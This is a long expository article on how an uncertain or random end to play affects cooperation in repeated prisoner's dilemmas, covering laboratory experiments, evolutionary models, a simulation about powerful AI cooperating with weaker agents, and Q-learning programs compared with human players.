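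The subjects were 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, one student rolled a four-sided die in front of the others after each round to decide whether the game continued. The probability of continuing, δ, was 1/2 or 3/4, so games lasted an average of two or four rounds. In the other sessions, everyone knew that the games would last exactly two or four rounds. Students played each game with a new partner, and Dal Bó arranged the pairings so that nobody's conduct could affect how their later partners behaved.

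The table shows how often students cooperated from their fourth game on, when they had some experience.

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, two rounds on average | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Known, two rounds | 13% | 7% | – | – |
| Random, four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Known, four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

In single-round games, the cooperation rate was about 10 per cent in both kinds of session, so the two groups of students were probably similar. The gap in cooperation between random and known endings appeared in the first round, when both groups could expect the same number of further rounds, and widened as the known end approached. Students don't seem to have overestimated how long random games would last. When Dal Bó asked people to guess the length of such a game, 93 per cent guessed correctly or too low.

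Backward induction implies no cooperation in a game known to last four rounds, yet 35 per cent of the students cooperated in the first round. Random death would therefore have less room to increase cooperation than the theory suggests.

Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs to test the basic threshold. The lowest δ at which steady cooperation is an equilibrium was 0.54 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. At δ = 1/2, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds with the first set and 19 per cent with the second. The stricter threshold, which allows for doubt about the partner, is two-thirds for both sets, so it can't explain the difference. Players with the first set could have sustained taking turns, but Dal Bó found only weak signs that they did.

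The students did not behave as if they were reasoning backward from the end of the session, although everybody knows that a laboratory session must end. In theory, a shared limit of this kind is enough to destroy cooperation. But when δ was 3/4, cooperation fell to about 25 per cent by round seven and then recovered to about 31 per cent by round twelve. Dal Bó explains the fall partly by students punishing defections, and the recovery by some of those punishments ending.

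### How high does the chance of another round have to be?

Dal Bó and Fréchette gave 266 students at New York University much more practice. Each student played between 23 and 77 games that ended at random, all with the same δ and payoffs. Defecting on a cooperator earned 50 points, mutual defection 25 and cooperating with a defector 12. Mutual cooperation earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session.

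The last two columns show how often students cooperated in the first round, averaged over all their games.

| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Basic threshold | Stricter threshold | Cooperation at δ = 1/2 | Cooperation at δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% | 85% |

Cooperation was rare when δ was below the basic threshold, and it became rarer with practice. In games that began after about 110 rounds of play, less than 6 per cent of students opened by cooperating. The figure was 22 per cent when δ lay between the two thresholds and 71 per cent when it was above the stricter one.

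Cooperation fell in many of the sessions behind those averages. In eight of the fifteen sessions with a δ above the basic threshold, students cooperated less in the last game than in the first. This happened even in three of the nine sessions above the stricter threshold.

The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools the raw data from 15 studies with 2,415 subjects. By the fifteenth game, 53 per cent of subjects opened by cooperating when δ was above the basic threshold, compared with 17 per cent when it was below. For the stricter threshold the figures were 63 and 20 per cent, so more than a third of experienced players began by defecting even when δ was above it.

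People cooperate more when δ is well above the stricter threshold. Three of the treatments in the survey had δ = 0.875. In one, the stricter threshold was 0.4, and 86 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round of the seventh game. In the other two, the threshold was 0.8, and no more than 35 per cent did. Agents are therefore unlikely to cooperate much when the death rate is only just low enough to make cooperation possible.

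### Learning from earlier games

Practice also changes how strongly people respond to δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how first-round cooperation depends on the payoffs and δ at different levels of experience. For our payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their estimates imply the following rates.

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 43% | 51% | 58% |
| Seventh game | 20% | 43% | 63% |
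| Fifteenth game | 10% | 43% | 75% |

Raising δ from 0 to 0.9 raises cooperation by about 15 percentage points in the first game and 65 in the fifteenth. Most of the increase between those games comes from people learning to defect when there are no future rounds. This probably explains much of why the early experiments found so little effect, since their subjects never had the chance to learn. The estimates above treat the effect of δ as smooth, so they can't show a jump at a threshold.

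Luck partly determines what people learn. According to the survey, someone whose last game ran for fifteen rounds instead of five is about 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next partner, even though δ hasn't changed. Someone whose last partner opened by cooperating is 12 points more likely to do so. Most people can work out the expected length of a game when asked, so Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that a long game may change their view of what cooperation is worth, rather than their estimate of how long games last.

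The order of conditions also affects cooperation. In Dal Bó's experiment, students playing at δ = 1/2 cooperated 15 per cent of the time if they had just played single-round games, and 38 per cent if they had just played at δ = 3/4. Two groups facing the same risk may therefore behave differently because one had longer partnerships earlier. An experiment on death rates would need to control for this, for instance by using the same sequence of random lengths in several sessions.

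### Why a known end does less harm than expected

Some experiments have found no clear increase in cooperation when the end is random. In *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, Normann and Wallace (2004) had 80 students in London play one long game each, under one of four rules for ending it. Every game lasted at least 22 rounds, and the table shows cooperation over the first 22.

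| What the students knew | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| The game ends after round 22 | 42% |
| The game lasts at least 22 rounds | 51% |
| After round 22, each further round has a 1/6 chance | 60% |
| After round 22, each further round has a 5/6 chance | 61% |

Cooperation did not differ significantly between the ending rules. It dropped significantly in the last three rounds only when students knew when the game would end. Students with a 1/6 chance of another round cooperated as much as those with a 5/6 chance, although steady cooperation is an equilibrium only with the higher chance.

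This is weak evidence that the ending makes no difference. Each rule had only ten pairs, and under the known end their cooperation ranged from almost none to every round. With so much variation, chance could easily have produced the gap of nearly 20 points or hidden a larger one. The students also played the game only once, so they could not use what they had learned in a second game. A later version of the study, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (Normann and Wallace, 2011), suggests that people may need to repeat the whole game before backward induction has much effect.

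Jim Engle-Warnick and Robert Slonim found a similar result in trust games, in which one player decides whether to rely on another. They compared games of five known rounds with games that continued after each round with probability 0.8. Inexperienced players trusted each other equally in both, but by the last ten of fifty games, players trusted each other more when the end was random.

Beginners have a sensible reason to treat known and random endings alike. Suppose a player in a game of exactly ten rounds, with our payoffs, is choosing between grim trigger and permanent defection. If the partner uses grim trigger, grim trigger earns 30 points and permanent defection earns 14. If the partner always defects, grim trigger earns 9 and permanent defection earns 10. Grim trigger has the higher expected score if the chance of meeting a grim-trigger partner is more than one in seventeen, the same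 threshold as in a random-end game with δ = 0.9. The known end matters only when players also consider cooperating for a while and defecting near the end.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that people take a long time to learn this. They reanalysed data on 340 subjects from five earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which students played 20 or 30 games with a known length of four or eight rounds. Some students played an easier version of the prisoner's dilemma (T = 5 and S about −1.8 on the scale of our payoffs) and others played a harder one (T = 8 and S about −4.7).

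In every experiment examined, people gradually adopted the same kind of plan. They cooperated until a certain round, or until their partner defected, and defected from then on. The planned round of defection then moved earlier from game to game, as backward induction implies, but only slowly. In the new eight-round games, cooperation fell sharply after about six rounds when students were inexperienced, and after four or five by the end of the session.

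Meanwhile, cooperation in the opening round of the easier eight-round game rose to nearly 90 per cent. Students were learning to stop defecting at random early in the game while also learning to defect near the end. Simulations based on their behaviour suggest that cooperation could remain fairly common even after far more practice, at least in games as favourable to it as this one.

Game length seems to matter mainly because it changes the odds at which cooperation is worth trying. Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs that made these odds the same in the easier four-round game and the harder eight-round game. Students cooperated in the first round about equally often in both, usually 40 to 60 per cent of the time, although eight rounds require more steps of backward reasoning.

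This limits how far we can generalise from Dal Bó's comparison, which covered only games averaging two or four rounds. In games that short, a known end quickly reduces cooperation. In partnerships of eight rounds or more, most of the early cooperation may survive a known end for as long as experiments have run, so a random end would help mostly in the later rounds.

Volodymyr Lugovskyy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared endings in public goods games, where group members decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. According to the survey, people didn't contribute more when the end was random, but their contributions fell less between the first round and the last.

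### Do people respond to the risk or to the future?

If people cooperate because another round may follow, they should stop when they learn that none will. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens tested this by letting players in a random-end game choose one move in case the round was the last and another in case it wasn't. Players cooperated more when the round wasn't the last, and few cooperated in a last round even when told that the other player had. The survey cites this as evidence that people cooperate mainly so that their partner will cooperate later. Tests of generosity also do little to predict who cooperates when cooperation is an equilibrium.

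This fits the idea that the chance of surviving, rather than the chance of dying, supports cooperation. A direct test would compare games that end at random with games that never end, but no laboratory can run an endless game. The nearest substitute is to make later rounds certain but worth less, so players face something like impatience instead of a risk that the game will end.

Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel compared four ways of representing the future:

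- The game has a random end and every round pays the same.
- Players are sure of a fixed number of rounds, with shrinking payoffs, and a random end follows.
- The rounds are again certain and the payoffs shrink, but a single game of a different kind replaces everything after them.
- Players complete rounds in blocks and learn only after each block whether the game had already ended, in which case the later rounds don't count.

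Under each method, they used one set of payoffs that made steady cooperation an equilibrium and another that didn't. According to the survey, people cooperated more with the favourable payoffs under all four methods. The difference was largest with the ordinary random end and smallest when shrinking payoffs came before a random end.

People therefore respond to a shrinking future roughly as they do to an uncertain one, as the theory implies, but not to the same degree. Most studies find no link between dislike of risk and cooperation in these games, though one did, so there is little evidence that the uncertainty itself puts people off cooperating. Katerina Sherstyuk and colleagues paid some players for every round and others only for the last. The two schemes give different incentives only to people who mind risk, and players behaved much the same under both.

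*Facing the Grim Truth* removes another source of doubt, the partner's strategy, by having people play against robots that they know use grim trigger. Players then only have to consider whether δ is high enough for cooperation to be worthwhile. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking responded more strongly to δ. Among those who did badly, cooperation depended on how patient they said they were, though patience should not have mattered in such a short session. A change in the death rate might therefore alter some people's behaviour much less than predicted by the equations.

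### When people leave and others play on

In nearly all these experiments, the same die roll ends the game for both players. Each then starts again with someone else, so the end of the game is more like the end of a partnership than the death of a person. To learn about mortality, we need experiments in which one player leaves and the rest continue.

Some experiments change people's partners without removing anybody. Dal Bó reports that in an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs with δ = 0.9, people who kept the same partner cooperated 55 per cent of the time, while those who got a new partner every round cooperated 6 per cent of the time. Both groups could expect to play ten rounds. The difference supports the point that a long life does little to increase cooperation if partnerships are short and new partners know nothing about each other.

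In *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, Camera and Casari found that anonymous people who keep meeting one another can sustain cooperation, and that some ways of monitoring and punishing conduct help significantly.

*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) varied the number of players while keeping the basic threshold the same, and found that cooperation fell as groups grew. A larger group that stops playing when any member dies would have this problem in addition to its shorter expected life.

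The experiment in *Birth, death and public good provision* (Duffy and Lafky, 2015) probably comes closer to birth and death than any other. In it, 152 students in Pittsburgh played a public goods game in groups of four. Each round, a student divided 100 tokens between a private account, which paid the student 10 cents a token, and a shared account, which paid every member 4 cents a token. Contributing a token therefore earned the group 16 cents but left the contributor 6 cents worse off.

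In the ordinary version, the same four students played together for 12 rounds. In the version with turnover, each group lasted 36 rounds, and every three rounds a newcomer replaced one member, who left to collect the money. Most students still played 12 rounds, but the members of a group reached their last rounds at different times.

Contributions fell less over time with turnover than without it. They also fell less within each student's own lifetime, so the arrival of generous newcomers doesn't fully explain the difference. Students in their last round gave significantly more than students in the last round of the ordinary version.

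None of this shows an effect of random death, because the departures followed a fixed schedule and each newcomer received a card stating how many rounds they would play. Since everybody knew their own last round, a self-interested player had no reason to contribute in any round, with or without turnover. Newcomers also learned nothing about what the group had done before, so no record could follow a player or pass to a successor. Duffy and Lafky's results suggest that people cooperate more when they don't all reach the end together, perhaps because those about to leave are still playing with others who have rounds left.

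Even that benefit may depend on the game, since the overlapping-generations experiments by Offerman, Potters and Verbon in 2001 and by Xu and Potters in 2018 showed little sign of it. Both used two generations at a time, whereas Duffy and Lafky used four. In a related 1999 study, Joep Sonnemans and colleagues moved people between groups, but players who left one group joined another, which is more like changing jobs than dying.

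A test of random death could compare two versions of the same game. In one, a single draw gives the pair an 81 per cent chance of continuing. In the other, each player has a separate 90 per cent chance of surviving, and a player who outlives their partner receives a fixed income until they die. In both versions δ is 0.81, so the incentive to cooperate is the same. If people still behaved differently, the cause would have to be something about death that the standard model leaves out, such as how they feel about outliving a partner.

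A second test could give survivors new partners, who would see the survivor's record in one group but not in the other. With our payoffs and a 60 per cent chance of surviving each round, steady cooperation is an equilibrium in the first group but not in the second. Both groups would have the same death rate and the same average life of two and a half rounds. The experiments described here test how people respond to the chance that a game will stop. None of them makes either comparison, and none makes a player's survival depend on their score.

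## Does random death favour cooperation in evolving populations?

Bacteria can't consider whether another round is likely, as the people in those experiments could, but a successful strategy can still become common among them because the individuals that use it leave more offspring. In evolutionary models of this process, each individual inherits a strategy, plays it and reproduces in proportion to its score. The same mathematics can describe people who copy successful neighbours, or an experimenter who copies the best agents in a tournament among language models.

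In these models, random death still shortens relationships, but it also frees places for newcomers. Whether that helps cooperation depends on which agents compete for those places.

### When reciprocity can survive

Biologists often use a simpler prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a larger benefit, b. Suppose nearly everyone plays tit for tat and a mutant appears that always defects. Two tit-for-tat players can each expect (b−c)/(1−δ) in total, where δ is the chance of another round. The mutant gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit for tat therefore does better if

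(b−c)/(1−δ) > b, or δ > c/b.

In direct reciprocity, individuals return help to those who have helped them. According to a general rule given by the biologist Martin Nowak, this kind of cooperation can evolve only if the chance of another meeting is greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit. If the benefit is three times the cost, the chance must be more than one in three.

Higher background mortality makes the condition harder to meet. If a pair lasts until either partner dies, δ is again s². Reciprocity can persist at death rates of up to 42 per cent a round when the benefit is three times the cost, but only up to 11 per cent when the benefit is 1.25 times the cost.

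Barthold Jones, Lenart and Baudisch (2018), in *Complexity of the relationship between life expectancy and overlap of lifespans*, calculated what proportion of their lives two individuals born at the same time can expect to share. If the risk of death is the same at every age, they share half of an average life, however long that is. The proportion is higher in species whose members nearly all die at about the same age. In the paper's simulations, most changes in mortality that lengthened life also increased the proportion shared. The exception was slower ageing, which let a few individuals far outlive their peers.

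Meeting the condition δ > c/b protects tit for tat from a few defectors, but doesn't let a few tit-for-tat players take over a population of defectors. For that they must meet one another often enough, which with random pairing means making up a share of the population larger than

c(1−δ)/[δ(b−c)].

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is about 6 per cent at δ = 0.9 and 50 per cent at δ = 0.5. A higher death rate therefore makes reciprocity harder both to start and to maintain.

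A known final round can destroy cooperation even though the agents in these models don't reason backward. Mutants that defect only in the last round spread first, then mutants that start defecting one round earlier, and so on.

### Long lives and choosy partners

Long lives can also help cooperation when individuals choose their partners. In *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008) simulated individuals that inherit both how cooperative they are and how cooperative a partner must be for them to stay. Neither trait changes in response to a partner's behaviour. After each round, a dissatisfied individual can leave and pair up at random with someone else.

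An individual does best if its partner does most of the work, but partners will keep leaving an individual that contributes too little. Yam explains in *Choosiness for Cooperation* that repeated separations harm the individual, and that cooperation and choosiness rise together when individuals play many rounds, which is equivalent to having a long life.

A short life gives individuals little reason to be choosy about partners. Suppose changing partners loses an individual 2 points and a better partner brings an extra half point a round. The change is worthwhile only if the new partnership is likely to last more than four rounds. If most partnerships are shorter than that, individuals do better to keep a poor partner, so being a poor partner has few consequences.

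This seems to contradict Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's result that freedom to leave can ruin cooperation, but their players can defect and then start again with a stranger. In McNamara and colleagues' simulation, an individual's level of cooperation is fixed, so a stingy individual is just as stingy with the next partner.

### When a death leaves an empty place

Random death accompanies the spread of cooperation in one well-known model. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, a 2006 letter to *Nature* by Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, describes a network in which each individual has k neighbours. Cooperators pay c for each neighbour to receive b, while defectors pay nothing. At each step a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with their offspring, with higher scorers more likely to succeed. This process is called death–birth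 updating.

Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, the benefit of cooperation must be more than four times its cost for selection to favour it. Here, "favour" means that the descendants of a single cooperator take over the population more often than they would by luck alone. The rule is an approximation for large populations in which the game has only a small effect on reproduction.

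The rule comes from comparing a cooperator and a defector who both border the empty place. Each has k−1 other neighbours. Because offspring settle next to their parents, cooperators tend to live near cooperators, and on average the cooperator has one more cooperator among those other neighbours than the defector has. The extra cooperator gives it a benefit of b, but it also loses c for each of its k neighbours, so its average payoff is higher than the defector's by b − ck.

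The agents in this calculation don't remember past moves or expect future ones. Cooperators help everyone around them, including defectors, and the rule contains no survival probability. So neither fear of death nor the prospect of meeting again can explain the result.

*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) compares four ways of replacing individuals, which makes it easier to see what matters. The results below are for large networks in which everyone has k equally important neighbours.

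| Who dies | Who reproduces | Does selection favour cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | A neighbour of the dead individual, more likely one with a high score | Yes, if b/c > k |
| A neighbour of the parent, more likely one with a low score | Anyone, at random | Yes, if b/c > k |
| A neighbour of the parent, at random | Anyone, more likely one with a high score | Never |
| Anyone, more likely one with a low score | A neighbour of the dead individual, at random | Never |

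One arrangement with random death supports cooperation and another doesn't, and the same is true when death depends on the score. Cooperation spreads only when neighbours compete with one another for a place.

When the whole population competes, the relevant comparison is between a cooperator and the defector next to it. The cooperator again has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same amount of help, but the cooperator has a lower payoff because it also gives help.

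The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't fit the simple form with a single cost and benefit, but Allen and colleagues give a way to convert them, which yields a benefit of 3.5 and a cost of 1.5. At that ratio, about 2.3, selection would favour cooperation on a large ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not in a network where everyone has three or more.

The rule in the *Nature* paper could apply even to an immortal population, because the individual that "dies" need not actually die. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* points out that the rule works equally well for social learning, in which a random individual reconsiders its strategy and copies one of its neighbours, more often a successful one.

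### When a partner's death puts you in danger

Cooperation has a more direct advantage when the chance of death depends on payoffs. *A two-player iterated survival game* (Wakeley and Nowak, 2018) takes up the naturalist Peter Kropotkin's idea that harsh conditions favour mutual aid. In this game, the payoffs are the chances of surviving each step, and anyone whose partner dies must go on alone. Each individual either always cooperates or always defects.

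In one of Wakeley and Nowak's examples, a lone individual has a 30 per cent chance of surviving a step. The first row below gives the chances for individuals with partners. The other rows, calculated from their formulas, give the chances of surviving a longer game.

| Steps | Cooperator with a cooperator | Defector with a cooperator | Cooperator with a defector | Defector with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
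| 1 | 80% | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 37% | 35% | 19% | 22% |
| 6 | 10.1% | 6.1% | 3.1% | 2.8% |

A single step is a prisoner's dilemma, since defecting improves an individual's chances of survival whatever its partner does. After three steps, cooperating is better with a cooperative partner, and from five steps on, it is better whatever the partner does. Defecting makes an individual more likely to be alone in the next step. Two cooperators both survive a step with probability 0.64, compared with 0.54 for a mixed pair and 0.49 for two defectors.

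The advantage depends on how dangerous it is to be alone. In another of Wakeley and Nowak's examples, cooperating improves an individual's chance of surviving each step, but a lone individual's chance is 90 per cent, higher than anyone's with a partner. In a long enough game defectors do better, because they are more likely to lose their partners and are then safer alone.

Salagnac and Wakeley (2021), in *The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game*, allowed players to start by cooperating and defect later. Cooperation can persist in this game even when both players know exactly when it will end. In the example above, suppose two steps remain and both players intend to defect in the second. A player who cooperates now has a 49.6 per cent chance of surviving to the end, while one who defects now has a 48.6 per cent chance. Cooperating until the last step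 is therefore an equilibrium, however long the game.

### A cost of staying alive

*High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* reaches a similar conclusion in a game where players collect points. Its individuals also either always cooperate or always defect, and must cover a survival cost each round. Let x be the expected number of rounds that two cooperators play together, and z the number that a defector can spend exploiting a cooperator. A population of unconditional cooperators can resist defectors if

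x/z > T/R.

With our payoffs, T/R is 5/3. If exploited cooperators die after one round and mutual cooperators always survive, two rounds are enough for mutual cooperation to outscore defection, because two cooperators collect 6 points each while a defector gets only 5 before its partner dies.

The survival cost must be high enough to kill exploited cooperators but low enough for agents who cooperate with each other to survive. The paper's simulation began with 1,000 agents, 30 per cent of them cooperators, and used payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Defectors took over when the survival cost was 1, and cooperators predominated when it was 2.

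Cooperators also need to be common enough at the start. With our payoffs and games of up to four rounds, they must make up more than 36 per cent of the population if the cost is half a point. If the cost is 2 points, mutual defectors die as well, and 12.5 per cent is enough.

A reviewer of Oleg Smirnov's *High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* asked what the defector earns in the rounds after its partner dies. If it earns nothing, it may soon die too. Smirnov replied that the 5 points already collected still count towards reproduction, and that cooperation would evolve either way. A more serious problem would arise if the defector could find new partners, because it could then earn 5 points every round by exploiting a new cooperator and would lose nothing by killing the previous one.

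The reviewers also questioned the restriction to two fixed strategies. A defector that took little enough to keep its partner alive might do better than either, much as a mild virus can spread further than one that quickly kills its host. Smirnov accepted this as a limitation of the model.

### What happens if death ignores conduct

These results depend on defectors endangering their partners. If every player had the same chance of surviving a round regardless of anyone's moves, exploitation would last as long as mutual cooperation, so the ratio x/z would be 1. Because T/R is always greater than 1, unconditional cooperation would then fail at every death rate.

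Adding random death to a survival-cost model can even destroy existing cooperation. In one example, a player survives a round with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.95 after exploiting someone and 0.5 after being exploited. If there is no limit on the number of rounds, two cooperators can expect to play 5.3 rounds together, while an exploiter and its victim can expect 1.9. The ratio is 2.8, so cooperation is stable. If everyone also faces an extra 20 per cent risk of dying each round for reasons unrelated to the game, the two durations fall to 2.1 and 1.4 rounds, the ratio falls to about 1.4, and defectors can invade. With these survival probabilities, any extra risk above about 13 per cent allows defectors to invade.

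Payoff-linked death gives an agent a reason to protect its partner's survival, but random death weakens that reason because the partner is more likely to die anyway.

Smirnov suggests that longevity may be a consequence of cooperation rather than its cause. The evidence from animals is mixed. Downing, Cornwallis and Griffin (2015), in *Sex, long life and the evolutionary transition to cooperative breeding in birds*, describe both possibilities in species where some adults help to raise others' young. Barthold Jones and colleagues cite an analysis of birds which found that long life came first. Simulations in *The evolution of ageing in cooperative breeders* show that long life can also result from cooperative breeding, and that each may reinforce the other. Whichever came first, these findings don't suggest that a higher risk of random death would favour cooperation.

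### Joseph Chu's simulation

Some writers on AI have drawn broader conclusions from models in which uncooperative agents die out. Joseph Chu wrote a simulation to explore whether a powerful AI might have a selfish reason to cooperate with weaker agents, including people. Its players meet in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and die if their points fall to zero. Points also serve as power, so a player with more points faces different payoffs from a player with fewer. Anyone who defects first against a player with a clean record becomes known as an aggressor.

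Two of the strategies matter most. An Opportunist defects against weaker players and plays tit for tat with stronger ones. An Avenger plays grim trigger and also retaliates against known aggressors who have never harmed it.

With Avengers present, the strategies that never attack first usually won if the game went on long enough. In a typical run with 150 players, about 25 per cent of the 60 peaceful players were alive after 200 rounds, compared with less than 1 per cent of the others. When Chu started with 50 Avengers and 50 Opportunists, about 25 Avengers survived and no Opportunists did. Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes outlived everyone else. Tit for tat with an opening defection against aggressors didn't prevent this.

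Chu also tried replacing the public label with alliances, in which an attack on one member made an enemy of all the others. The result was much the same, and it held up fairly well even when the victim of an attack had a 50 per cent chance of being mistaken for the attacker.

The main objection is that Chu put the punishment into the population at the start. One commenter asked why agents would choose whom to fight based on past aggression against third parties instead of some other criterion. Chu answered that doing so greatly improves their chances of survival, but that is true only if enough others already do it. An agent that punishes alone takes on extra fights for everyone else's benefit. The simulation shows who survives from a given mix of strategies, so it can't show whether Avengers would become common in the first place.

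A weak player's safety also depends on having allies strong enough to punish an attacker. Chu suggests that the argument could apply to several AI systems of nearly equal power. Allies give much less protection against a system stronger than all the others combined. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to be cautious about relying on reciprocity between unequal players.

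Players in Chu's simulation die because they lose points, often after others have punished them. Chu's reported comparisons vary the strategies and reputations, but not the rule for dying. Isolating the effect of death would require running the same population without deaths, and again with the same number of deaths assigned at random.

### The fragility of life

In *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Kristian Rönn argues that natural selection can favour a trait that helps its carriers for a while and then destroys the population they depend on. Rönn calls these traits "kamikaze mutations" and suggests that life may tend to destroy itself through them. On this view, we see a great deal of cooperation on Earth partly because we could only have evolved in an ecosystem that had avoided such a mutation.

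Rönn illustrates the point with ten billion sealed rooms, each containing its own ecosystem. If each room has a one in six chance of destroying itself in every generation, about one room is left after 126 generations. Its inhabitants would look back on a long, stable history and might conclude that life is resilient, when they had only been lucky.

Smaller-scale cases are known. When the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* runs short of food, it forms colonies that share resources, but free riders can evolve that consume without contributing until the colony dies out. Rönn also points to mass extinctions that living things may have caused. About 2.4 billion years ago, for example, cyanobacteria began releasing oxygen, which was poisonous to many other organisms. Rönn counts the apparent absence of alien civilisations and the present risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI as further evidence,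 though both have many other possible explanations.

Rönn raises a strong objection to the hypothesis in reply to a reader. If life is diverse enough, a single mutation is unlikely to kill all of it, and the survivors can recover and settle into a new balance. The extinctions on Rönn's list fit this objection at least as well as they fit the hypothesis, since life continued after every one. But even if the hypothesis were true, we would see only survivable extinctions in our own past, so we can't test it against Earth's history. Rönn admits not knowing how likely the hypothesis is, and suggests testing it with detailed evolutionary simulations and searches for life elsewhere in the solar system.

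Even if the hypothesis is right, it concerns populations that die *because* their members exploit one another. Random disasters don't change the expected share of cooperative populations. If 20 of 100 populations are cooperative and disasters destroy 50 at random, on average 10 of the remaining 50 will be cooperative, which is still one in five.

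## Do learning algorithms and language models respond to the chance that play ends?

Simple learning programs tend to cooperate more when another round is more likely, though usually less than people would. Language models vary more. Some change their moves sharply when the chance of ending changes, while others play much the same regardless. In one experiment, what the game was called mattered more than the fact that it had a last round.

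### How an ending enters the learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different moves, receives points and comes to prefer the moves that led to high totals. Most of the work on repeated games uses a simple version, Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry is the number of points the program expects from now on if it makes a certain move in a certain situation. The situation is often just what both players did in the previous round. After each round the program adjusts one entry:

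new estimate = (1−α) × old estimate + α × target.

The learning rate, α, determines how far the estimate moves towards the target. What the program learns about the future depends on what that target includes.

With a discount factor, play never has to stop, and the target is the points from this round plus δ times the best estimate for the next situation. With our payoffs and δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 points, so the target after each cooperative round is 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30.

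With a random stop and no discounting, the target is 3 + 30 = 33 if the game continues, which happens nine times in ten, and 3 if it ends. The average is again 30, but the individual targets vary much more. At a learning rate of 0.15, a single early stop cuts the estimate from 30 to about 26, and a few short games in a row might make defection look better for a while. Similarly, a long game makes people more willing to cooperate in the next one.

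A programmer who uses both a random stop and a discount factor to represent the same ending counts it twice. A programmer can also fail to count the ending at all. If the program doesn't mark the end of a game and treats the opening of the next game as the next situation, the ending removes nothing from the learning target, and the program learns as if the old game had continued into the new one.

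Training time limits are harder to interpret. Programmers often cut games off after a fixed number of rounds to save time, and the effect of a ten-round limit depends on two details of the program:

- If the target drops the future at round ten and the program can see the round number, it learns to defect in round ten, then in round nine, and so on. The updates do the work of backward induction without any reasoning.
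- If the target drops the future but the program can't see the round number, about one target in ten lacks a future. To the program, the fixed limit looks much like a 10 per cent chance of ending.
- If the target still includes the next estimate when the game is cut off, the limit doesn't change how the program values the future.

The line "games last ten rounds" in an experiment's description could therefore mean a known end, something like a random end, or no end.

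### Q-learners and people

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared Q-learners with people at four values of δ. They used the payoffs from Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiments, with three rewards for mutual cooperation. Each pair of Q-learners trained together until neither had changed its preferred moves for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion rounds. The researchers then recorded the pair's next 1,000 rounds. They did this with 1,000 pairs for every combination of δ and reward.

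The table shows how often the Q-learners cooperated, with the figures for people at the middle reward as a benchmark.

| δ | Q-learners, reward 32 | Q-learners, reward 40 | Q-learners, reward 48 | People, reward 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0.4% | 31% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 39% | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 55% | 60% | 83% |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve combinations, and the difference was significant in eight. The gap was widest at δ = 0.75 with a reward of 40, where the Q-learners almost never cooperated even though δ was well above both the basic threshold of 0.40 and the stricter one of 0.61.

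Here δ is a discount factor and the Q-learners don't die, so the results strictly concern impatience, which is equivalent to a random end for players who are indifferent to risk.

How strongly the programs respond to the chance of another round depends on how much they explore, meaning how often they try random moves during training. The programs in the table made about 20 random tries for each entry in their estimates. With 1,000 tries per entry and a reward of 40, the Q-learners still never cooperated at δ = 0.75, but they cooperated about 20 per cent of the time at δ = 0.9 and 85 per cent at δ = 0.95, slightly more than people did. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 added about 16 percentage points with little exploration and 65 with a lot.

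### Cooperation without a threat

The Q-learners also cooperated differently from people, who mostly used tit for tat and grim trigger. Q-learners that always trained with the same partner hardly ever learned grim trigger. When the reward was 48 and δ was at least 0.9, more than half of them learned a strategy of cooperating only after both players had defected in the previous round. Two players using this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

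This pattern is never an equilibrium when both players follow it, because either could gain by defecting when the other is about to cooperate. But it can arise by accident. Suppose both programs have been defecting, and each one's estimate for defecting happens to fall below its estimate for cooperating. If they switch at about the same time, both get the higher reward, which raises their estimates for cooperating after mutual defection. If they then stop exploring before learning enough about the alternatives, they keep following the pattern.

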